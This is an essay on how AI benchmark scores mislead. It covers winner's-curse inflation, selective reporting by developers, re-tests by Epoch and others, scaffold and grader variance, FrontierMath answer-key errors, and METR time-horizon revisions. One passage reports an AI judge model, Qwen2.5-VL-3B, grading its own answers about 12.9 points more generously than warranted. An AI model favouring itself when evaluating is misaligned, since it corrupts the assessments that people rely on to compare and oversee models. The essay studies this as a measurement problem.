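The true abilities of models on a public leaderboard are unknown, so nobody can directly measure how much the top score overstates the top model's ability. Xu and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). They treat the benchmark as if it were the whole pool of tasks, so a model's score on the full benchmark stands in for its true ability. They then draw tasks from the benchmark at random, with repeats allowed, and rank the models on those tasks. The top scorer's result on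 the draw usually exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark, and this difference can only be luck. They repeat the draw thousands of times and average the differences.

Each draw is smaller than the benchmark, with 268 tasks for a benchmark of 500. The models' actual scores already include some luck, so two equally good models may score a point apart, and using full-sized draws would overstate how much of that gap is real. Smaller draws are noisier, which makes gaps of this size matter less. The extra noise also exaggerates the excess, so Xu's group scales the average back down by multiplying it by the square root of 268/500, or 0.73.

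The main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. The February 2026 snapshot has 173 entries, each a model together with the agent software that runs it. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%. RULER estimates the inflation at 0.9 points, which lowers both to 78.3%. If all 173 entries had been equally good and had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the top score would have been almost five points too high. The estimate is much smaller because most entries were far behind and all faced the same tasks.

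An inflation of 0.9 points matters because new records often beat old ones by less. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9. When Xu's team re-ranked the entries on random draws of tasks, the top three entries came first 30.5%, 29.0% and 26.4% of the time. They put 13 entries in a leading group whose order can't be determined from the test.

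Xu and colleagues applied the same method to 14 benchmarks. The adjustment to the top score exceeded one point on seven of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Adjusted top score (%) | Entries in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.67 | 71.17 | 9 |
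| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 1 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 2 |

The two largest adjustments are on tests with only 50 tasks. Tau2 Telecom is also small, but its adjustment is smaller because its leader was clearly ahead of the rest and luck has little effect on a score near 100%.

To check for exaggeration without relying on theory, Xu's team split each benchmark in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points, or 0.73 after the correction. Top scores are inflated about 1.4 times as much on half a benchmark as on a whole one, so the 2.38-point difference suggests that top scores on the full tests are inflated by something like 1.7 points.

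The correction removes most of the average excess but much less of the total error. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores are known, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the correction reduced this to 0.21. But the typical size of the error (its root mean square) fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55. Most of the remaining error is random and could have raised or lowered the score. RULER can also overcorrect when a leader is well ahead. In the example with success rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracts about 0.18 points although the true excess is close to zero.

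Among equally good models, bad luck makes the lowest-ranked scores too low, like the 76.2% in the example of ten. A leaderboard's scores are therefore too spread out, rather than too high overall.

Even a lead that would survive a re-test may mean less than it appears to. *Position* (Oh, 2026), a paper on claims that a model is the "state of the art", examined ten leaderboards that average results over several subjects or datasets. For every pair among roughly the top 20 models, Oh tested whether the model with the better average won on more than 60% of the datasets, whether its lead was more than a fifth as large as the variation in that lead between datasets, and whether it would stay ahead without the fifth of the datasets where its lead was largest. Depending on the leaderboard, between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one test. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic subjects,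 the failure rate was highest among the top ten models and did not fall as the number of subjects rose from 7 to 57.

Oh's main result, that more than half of comparisons are fragile, is less serious for language models than it sounds. A pair counts as fragile if it fails any of the three tests, and the rates for the two general language-model leaderboards were 39% and 44%. The worst results came from time-series forecasting, where the datasets have little in common. A model can also lose on most subjects and still have the better average. But the failures do show that a leader's advantage often depends on the mix of subjects, so a different test of the same general ability could easily have a different winner.

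### First results in medicine and genetics

Medical research has a longer record of how first results held up. Results there are usually selected by a threshold rather than by rank. Journals have favoured statistically significant results, and by convention an estimate must be at least about two standard errors from zero to count as significant. Ioannidis, in *Why Most Discovered True Associations Are Inflated*, points out that if a study is too small to detect an effect reliably but reports one anyway, the estimate will tend to be too large, because an accurate estimate would not have crossed the threshold.

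The size of this bias follows from the bell curve:

| True effect (standard errors) | Share of studies that find it significant | Average estimate in those studies, relative to the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 98% | 1.01 times |

Quadrupling a study's sample moves it down one row. The exaggeration is large in small studies and almost disappears in large ones, even though journals apply the same rule to both.

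Dumas-Mallet, Button and colleagues (2016), in *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies*, compared first results with later meta-analyses, which pool the studies on a question, for 663 associations between a risk factor or biological marker and one of 12 diseases. The meta-analyses confirmed 256 of the 359 significant effects reported in first studies. Even among the confirmed effects, 150 (59%) had been overstated by more than 50%, including 97 by more than 100%. The average first estimate was too high for all 12 diseases. The largest study on each question agreed with the meta-analysis much better, partly because large studies carry the most weight in it.

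The researchers counted a significant first finding as holding up if the meta-analysis was also significant and the first finding had overstated the effect by less than 100%. By that standard, 86.4% held up in one group of cognitive and behavioural studies and 6.3% in psychiatric genetics, so no single discount would have suited both.

A first result that is too high may encourage the publication of a second that is too low. Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2005), in *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research*, proposed that controversy appeals to researchers and editors, so the most extreme results on both sides of a question should appear early. They tested this on 44 meta-analyses of genetic associations, where studies are quick to do, and 37 of clinical trials, which take longer. In genetics, by the first point at which they could compare studies, the result most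 favourable to the association had appeared in 22 cases and the least favourable in 10. At the next point this reversed, with the least favourable result appearing in 15 cases and the most favourable in 5. They called this alternation the *Proteus phenomenon*, after the Greek god who kept changing shape. The variance between genetic studies fell over time. In the clinical trials they found neither the alternation nor a significant fall in variance.

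*Quantifying Selective Reporting and the Proteus Phenomenon* (Pfeiffer, Bertram and Ioannidis, 2011) estimated how strong these filters were in research on the genetics of Alzheimer's disease, using 1,167 results on 102 genetic markers. When a marker was new, a non-significant result was only 44% as likely to be published as a significant one (95% interval 32% to 63%). For later replications the figure was 84%, and the interval included 100%. In the two years after a first result, non-significant studies that leaned the same way as that result were 73% as likely to be published as those that leaned the other way.

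### Why the spread can narrow while the level stays put

In a hypothetical case, a treatment improves recovery by 20 points. The first study reports an improvement of 35, the second reports 5, and four later studies report 24, 16, 21 and 19. Someone who compared only the first study with the last four would see the estimate shrink by almost half. But the first two studies average 20, and so do the last four. The average was about right from the second study onwards, and the later results were less spread out. Estimates of COVID-19's reproduction number looked rather like this in late January 2020, when values of 0.3 and 5.47 appeared within four days of each other.

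Under the Proteus pattern, estimates should therefore converge without a steady fall in their average. If only high results attracted attention and nobody rewarded contradictions, the average would start too high and then fall.

Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017), in *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, looked for both patterns in 3,042 meta-analyses from all disciplines. Early studies did report more extreme effects in both directions, but mainly or only because they were less precise. Small studies overestimated effects, and this explained about 27% of the variance in results. The decline over time explained only 0.4%, was not significant in the main analysis, and may consist mostly of exaggeration in the first year. Small samples produce extreme results on their own, so a taste for controversy may not be needed to explain the early extremes.

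Readers of ecology research can easily mistake regression to the mean for a real decline in effect size. Fox and Costello (2022), in *Decline effects are rare in ecology*, examined 466 meta-analyses and found that only about 5% had a real directional change over time. Most of the other apparent trends looked like the result of studies appearing in random order, with more ordinary results following an extreme early one. "Rare" may be a little strong, because *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power* reports that smaller studies had larger effects in 17% of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution, and that tests of a single meta-analysis often miss a moderate bias.

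The level does fall in some fields. In intelligence research, *Effect Declines Are Systematic, Strong, and Ubiquitous* (Pietschnig, Siegel and colleagues, 2019) found that declines from the first study outnumbered increases by about two to one and were about twice as large. Regression to the mean alone would have produced roughly as many increases as declines. The declines were bigger when the first study was small and its effect large, which suggests that imprecise results were selected for large effects. The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that small trials published before the first very large trial of a treatment showed benefits about 10% greater, as a ratio of odds ratios, than small trials published afterwards. But *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* reports little systematic inflation,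 although some of the meta-analyses it used as replications included the original study, which would hide part of any decline.

So when early studies are small, the safer prediction is that estimates will converge. Whether their average also falls depends on whether results in one direction are more likely to pass the filter, and how much more likely.

### Which selections operate in AI

In AI research, which has no convention like the two-standard-error threshold, the previous record filters results in a similar way. Oh found that the share of papers claiming state-of-the-art performance in their abstracts often exceeds 30% at major AI conferences. Such a claim requires a score above the existing best, so a lucky result is more likely to qualify than an unlucky one. As in intelligence research, the filter is one-sided, because no developer gains from a surprisingly low score.

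Developers also choose which tests to report. *GardenBench* (2026), which introduces a daily test of language models, describes how companies publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and withhold weaker results. Suppose a new model and its main rival both have true scores of 79% on each of twenty 500-question tests. If the developer publishes only the six most favourable comparisons, the new model will appear to lead by 2.9 points on average, or by 2.0 points if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Chan (2024), in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, noticed that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four.

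However, a missing score is weak evidence of a bad one. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported MMLU score. Several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so the test no longer separates them.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a direct test for selective reporting, which compares how capable models appear on nine benchmarks that major developers report and on ten that they don't. The difference was not statistically significant, which is some reassurance against a large bias. But the test counted a benchmark as reported if any major developer had published a score on it even once, so it could miss a company that published its good results on a benchmark and withheld its bad ones.

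The choice of run or setup can matter more than the choice of test. OpenAI gave GPT-4o's score on MMLU as 88.7%, using a prompt that has the model reason in steps. Chan points out that it scored 87.2% with the method used for every other model in the comparison. A second run with OpenAI's prompt would probably have come close to 88.7%, because the higher score came from the setup rather than luck. Similarly, in the earlier example of five teams, whose setups differed by 15 points, the best result would be far above the average however many questions each team asked. The best setup gives a fair estimate of what a model can do at its best, but a poor estimate of how it compares with models that had an ordinary setup.

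Developers can test many versions of a model too. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers, has let companies test versions privately before deciding which to publish. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing 20 private versions raised the best score by about 50 points, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 57% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. Some of that gain may be real, because the versions may differ in quality, but it helps users only if they get the version that earned the score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged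 a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks, as quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

A developer can also exaggerate its lead without inflating its own score, by comparing its model with an older version of a competitor's. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with OpenAI's figures for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results.

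News coverage adds a further filter because it favors new records. If twenty equally good models came out in sequence and each took its own random test, the second would have a 1 in 2 chance of setting a record, the third 1 in 3, and so on. Luck alone would produce, on average, between two and three new records after the first model. Reporters who covered only those would describe steady progress where there was none. Contradictions also make news, and the Proteus phenomenon may have a counterpart in AI, with a spectacular score followed within days by an equally selective debunking. Forecasters therefore have some reason to be careful with the debunking as well as the original score.

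These filters don't affect a score if the testers fixed the test in advance and would have published the result whatever it was. Such a score could be too high or too low, and a forecaster has no reason to assume that it is too high. ARC Prize came close to this by publishing Astra's score at each level of reasoning effort, and a daily evaluation such as GardenBench can do the same if its operators publish every score. Readers can still reintroduce the selection themselves if they follow twenty such tests and remember only the most impressive result.

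## What happens when AI benchmark scores are measured again

If developers tend to publish their luckiest results, their scores should fall when someone else runs the same test. Epoch AI, a research group, checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that specialists can answer but other people can't easily look up. Epoch took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the developer's published score with its own.

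| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
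| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used an outside evaluator's result that Mistral had endorsed. The other seven scores come from the developers.

Epoch tested each model separately. It divided the difference between the developer's score and its own by the standard error of its own score, and counted the result as significant if its magnitude exceeded about 2. The largest magnitude was only 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a developer would have had to exaggerate by 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

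Taken together, the seven developers' scores probably have a small upward bias, though seven models on one test are thin evidence. Six of the scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. If each side were equally likely to score higher, at least six of the seven developers would do so about 6% of the time. The seven differences are much closer together than Epoch's standard errors would suggest, with a standard deviation of 1.0, so their average has a standard error of 0.4 and a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1 points. Epoch's standard errors would give the average a standard error of 1.0, making 1.1 points unremarkable, but they mostly reflect the luck of which questions are in the test, and both sides used the same questions.

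High scores did not fall more than low ones. A line fitted to the seven pairs has a revision slope of 1.01, so a forecaster should have subtracted about a point from every score and made no other adjustment. One would expect this when the models' abilities differ by up to 20 points and the errors are only a point or two.

Epoch's comparison can't show whether a model memorised the answers. A model that had seen the questions in training would score too high in both sets of runs, so its scores would still match. GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to repeat, because the model only has to choose one of four answers, and Epoch warns that results may differ on other benchmarks. The 1.1-point difference may not reflect exaggeration either, since a developer usually knows better than an outsider how to run its own model.

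*Close, But How Close?* (2026) found a larger gap in a larger comparison. The project, by Sam Donahue at SPAR's fellowship programme for AI safety research, matched developers' scores with independent scores for the same models and benchmarks. Across 194 pairs, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

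The project's pages give inconsistent figures for the average gap between scores. SPAR's *How We Built This* gives an example of two scores 0.2 points apart and describes that gap as typical of the average, which can't be right if the average is 5.0. The 0.2 is probably the mistake, because the 5.0 comes with an interval and Donahue (2026) repeats it in *About This Project*.

With 194 pairs, an interval that wide implies that the individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The independent score was probably higher in a fair number of pairs. Subtracting 5 points from every developer's score would remove the average bias but reduce the typical error in a single score only from about 12 points to 11.

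Some of that scatter may come from bad matches. The project used AI models to decide which names in three databases referred to the same model and whether the test conditions were comparable. If a developer reports a score for a version that reasons at length and the independent tester ran the quick version, the gap will be large even though nobody exaggerated. The project audited its own methods and found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models, rough conversions of scores to a common scale and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data to use.

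Even if the matching were perfect, there would be reason to expect a larger gap than the 1.1 points on GPQA Diamond. Independent testers tend to give every model the same setup, while developers can choose the one that suits their model, and this choice matters more on more complicated tests. Anyone predicting the independent score needs to allow for the gap whatever its cause, but it would be wrong to treat 5 points as a measure of dishonesty.

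### What moves a score when the model stays the same

Two runs of the same test with identical settings can give quite different scores. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) reports 23 runs of MiniMax-M2.7 on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks in which an AI agent must use outside software tools. The model's score ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

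The 18.9-point range is about as wide as expected for 23 runs with that standard deviation. A range grows as more runs are added, so the standard deviation is a better guide to interpreting a single score. Given this standard deviation, two single runs would typically differ by about 7.6 points, and it would take about 29 runs to reduce the standard error to one point.

The standard deviation of 5.4 points on LiveMCPBench is larger than repeated runs of the same tasks should produce. If the model had an independent 69.4% chance of solving each task in each run, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. It would be smaller if there were tasks the model always solved or always failed, as there were for the GPT-5 agent that METR tested. The larger figure suggests that hardly any of the results were stable from run to run, or that something changed many of them at once.

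The grading may be partly responsible. In every run, an AI model writes new criteria for each task and then decides whether the agent met them. An agent could therefore do the same thing twice and pass only once. Vaghasiya's team repeated whole runs rather than regrading the same work, so their results don't show how much of the variation came from the agent and how much from the grader. When human experts reviewed the agent's work on all 95 tasks in one run, they disagreed with 29 of the grader's verdicts.

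*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) isolated the effect of the judge by having eleven models that can interpret images each grade every model's conversations. The most generous judge gave an average score of 0.720 and the strictest gave 0.404, a difference of 0.32. The best and worst models' scores, averaged over all the judges, were 0.30 apart. Changing the judge could therefore move a score as much as replacing the worst model with the best.

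If one judge grades every model, its general leniency doesn't affect the ranking, but favouritism can. In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest of the eleven models, scored itself 12.9 points higher than its general leniency and the quality of its answers would explain.

Fixed grading rules avoid this variation but can repeat the same mistake. In one task that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708. The grading program looked for the digits "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and failed the agent. A correct answer would fail every time the task was run. Across four benchmarks, the experts disagreed with 92 of 496 verdicts. Vaghasiya's team offers its own benchmark as a remedy, so it has some interest in finding faults, but this example is hard to dispute.

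The prompt has a fairly small effect on scores, at least for simple tests. In a newsletter post on why scores are difficult to compare, Epoch AI examined four widely used programs for running GPQA Diamond. The programs had different instructions and default temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. When Epoch varied both the prompt and the temperature for the open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much.

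An agent's harness, often called its *scaffold*, also supplies its tools and instructions, and has a larger effect on scores. According to Epoch, switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The interface a tester uses to send requests can matter even more. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and a widely used standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

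Many companies host open models, and some do it badly. Epoch ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, trying each question up to three times and counting any remaining failure as a wrong answer. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, and others cut answers short. With one host, the reasoning effort setting never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

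These faults probably affect early scores most. Epoch found that hosts served GLM-4.6, then a new model, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and that bugs in new releases tend to disappear over time. Independent testers are under pressure to publish soon after a release, when the faults are most common, so their first scores will sometimes be too low and may make a developer's figure look exaggerated.

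Closed models have similar problems. When Epoch first tested a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, 21 of the 290 problems failed repeatedly because of connection errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch marked these as incorrect and gave the model 10%, and that a later run had no such errors. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, a score of 2%, but connection errors had affected eight others. It is very unlikely that it could have solved all eight, but doing so would have raised its score to 19%, so the 2% established little about its ability.

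### Large revisions

The best-known downward revision is for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could "get over 25%" on FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing for each question. No other model had then solved more than about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes Chen's figure as likely an upper bound.

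The 15-point drop is about four times the standard error of the difference, too large to be explained by luck. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more computing power, or that the problems might have been different, since OpenAI's set had 180 and Epoch's had 290. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the heavy use of computing, but not everyone who repeated the score included that detail.

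A forecaster who took 25% as the score of the model people would be able to use was badly wrong, but dismissing the announcement would have been a worse mistake, because even 10% was five times the previous best. Epoch later measured 38% for Gemini 3 Pro on its 290 problems, so ordinary models soon passed the level that o3 had needed exceptional resources to reach. Some of the rise may have come from Epoch's decision in November 2025 to let models use ten times as much text.

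Other revisions have raised scores. In January 2026, Epoch discovered that its grading program had rejected correct answers to one of the hardest FrontierMath problems. Five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved it, and Epoch raised their scores. Epoch also corrected a mistake in the wording of another problem and gave it again to every model that had scored above 10% on the test. Two of them solved it. The test has 48 problems, so each extra solution adds 2.1 percentage points.

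Developers sometimes revise their published scores within hours. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that scores on the hardest FrontierMath tier had changed. The score for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32) and then to 83% (34). The score for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% (34) to 80.5% (33) and back, while Astra's stayed at 97.6% (40). The counts in parentheses are the number of solved problems each percentage corresponds to, given that the tier had 41 private problems by then. Fable's apparent 10-point fall was a difference of four problems, and the standard error for a score of 83% on a test of that size is almost 6 points.

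The same page first listed Sol's score on a cybersecurity test as 5.5% and later as 11.5%. OpenAI told Forlini that it might restore the lower figure, because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. As with Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, a forecaster has to decide which setup the forecast covers before choosing how much to discount the score.

### When the test itself is wrong

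The largest upward revision came from correcting the questions. Epoch originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath's problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human reviewers checked the flags, the figure was 42%, six times the early estimate.

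Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, detailed in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest group, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7.

An error in the answer key or the wording usually makes a good answer look wrong, because a model is very unlikely to produce the faulty answer by chance. Epoch reported in posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that draws on several leaderboards, gives two systems' Tier 4 scores before and after the correction. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's mathematics system, AI co-mathematician, rose from 48% to 75.6%.

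Counting the faulty problems helps show how much of each rise the correction can explain. Tier 4 had 48 private problems before the change. Epoch removed 7 and corrected 12, so 29 were sound all along. If neither system received credit for a faulty problem, each system's correct answers before the change all came from those 29.

| System | Problems solved before | Share of the 29 sound problems | Score after correction |
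|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 | 59% | 72.5% |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 79% | 75.6% |

The correction accounts for the whole rise in the score of Google's system. It would have raised GPT-5.5's score from 35% to about 59%, which leaves another 14 points unexplained. To reach 72.5% through the correction alone, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve nearly all of the 12 corrected problems after solving only 59% of the sound ones. Some of the rise probably came from luck or from different settings in the second run. With 41 problems, the new score has a standard error of 7 points, so a 14-point gap is not very surprising. Digital Applied attributes most of the increase to the correction, which is about right.

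Errors of this kind produce a revision slope above 1. If 19 of 48 problems can't be solved as marked, every model's score is about 60% of what it should be. A model that should score 30% gets 18%, and one that should score 90% gets 54%. The corrected scores are about 1.66 times the first ones, so the best models gain the most points and the gaps between models widen. Anyone who expected a high score on the old Tier 4 to fall, and adjusted it towards the average, would have made the forecast worse.

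The faulty problems also capped the old scores at about 60%. As models approached that cap, their progress would have appeared to slow even if they were still improving. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected too little progress, and rerunning the old test any number of times would not have revealed the problem.

### Whether evidence accumulates

Most AI benchmark scores are measured only once. By contrast, many teams estimated COVID-19's reproduction number within months, so their estimates could be compared.

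*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results covered 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of these, which leaves about 900 with scores from more than one party. Both the developer and an independent tester had reported a result for only 180 combinations (0.4% of the total), close to the number of pairs that Donahue found.

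Most of the scores in the 98.2% of combinations with a single source come from independent testers, not developers. The share of combinations with a score from the developer alone was highest for tests of AI agents, at 15.1%, and was 0.8% for safety tests. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards whose operators run many models, including many obscure ones, through one set of tests. The collection also misses some published results, so the true share of combinations with a single source must be somewhat lower. Leading models on popular tests get more attention than average, as Epoch's comparison on GPQA Diamond shows.

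Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where two organisations did report the same measure, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences will be due to luck, because the 5% threshold is not adjusted for sample size. On a test of 200 questions with scores around 80%, two fair runs would differ by more than 5 points at most about a fifth of the time. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to produce differences this large in half of the cases unless most of the tests were very small.

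Published scores are hard to reproduce because the people who publish them seldom describe how they got them. Reuel and colleagues checked results for a minimal set of details, such as the temperature and maximum answer length, and found at least one missing for 96.5% of them. For the 180 combinations covered by both developers and independent testers, the testers supplied 16.6% of the basic details on average, and the developers supplied none. A tester who gets a different score often can't tell whether the first score was wrong or the setup was different.

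By the time anyone could measure a model's score again, there is usually a newer model. Fable 5 led the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 in June 2026, and by early September Anthropic's latest model was Fable 5.1. Testing takes money and staff time, and few people want a more accurate score for a model that its developer has already replaced. When Epoch gave models a larger text budget in November 2025, it reran only a selection of recent, high-performing ones. After correcting FrontierMath, it likewise started with a selection of notable models.

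The revised scores therefore come mainly from successful models. A weak model whose first score was too low because of a faulty connection may keep that score permanently. Estimates of how much scores change on re-testing are based mainly on successful models too, so they could easily be wrong for models outside the leading group.

Benchmarks change almost as quickly as the models they test. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued the 231 benchmarks that 11 leading developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the releases, and the fifteenth most common appeared in 16%.

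Some of this turnover is sensible, since developers have to replace tests that have become too easy and find new ones for new abilities. Baack and colleagues found that mathematics and coding tests became less common during the year, while tests of AI agents became more common. But agent scores are also the ones that most need repeating, because they depend most on the scaffold and have fewer independent results.

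Developers may keep using a benchmark after faults are found in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large test of expert knowledge. Baack's team found that more than 60% of the mentions of that test in the 2025 announcements came after that report.

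A forecaster will usually only ever get one score for a particular model and test, but evidence from similar scores accumulates. Forecasters can use seven developers' results on GPQA Diamond to help estimate what to expect from an eighth, and 23 runs of LiveMCPBench to judge how far to trust a single run by a similar agent. This works only if the new score resembles the old ones. A one-point correction learned from multiple-choice questions would not have helped with o3's 25%, and it would have adjusted scores on the old FrontierMath in the wrong direction.

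## How METR's time horizon estimates have been revised

METR has re-estimated many of its time horizons, which is rare for AI results, and published the old values beside the new ones. During 2026 it changed its tasks, the software that runs them and the way it fits the data. Some horizons rose and others fell, in one case by more than half.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. Times of two and eight hours give four hours (the square root of 2 × 8) instead of the ordinary average of five. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

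The AI model then attempts each task several times. METR now makes six runs per task, and each run either passes or fails. To these results it fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. With a *β* of 0.6, those chances are 70% and 30%.

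METR chooses the *h* and *β* that make the model's passes and failures most likely. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Sixteen variants together count as much as four unrelated tasks.

To get an interval, the program draws task families at random with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. The interval reflects how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, but doesn't account for errors in the human times or a curve of the wrong shape.

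The intervals around METR's time horizon estimates are wide, historically running from about half the estimate to about double it. METR's published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but one of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR, admitted to having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. Still, the same author saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

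### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, a program from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and its table gives both the old and new estimates for seven of them.

| Model | First value in minutes (95% interval) | Revised value in minutes (95% interval) | Change |
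|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

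The time horizon estimates for the five recent models rose, and those for the two versions of GPT-4 fell. Six of the seven revised estimates lie inside their old intervals, and the estimate for the later version of GPT-4 is just below its old interval.

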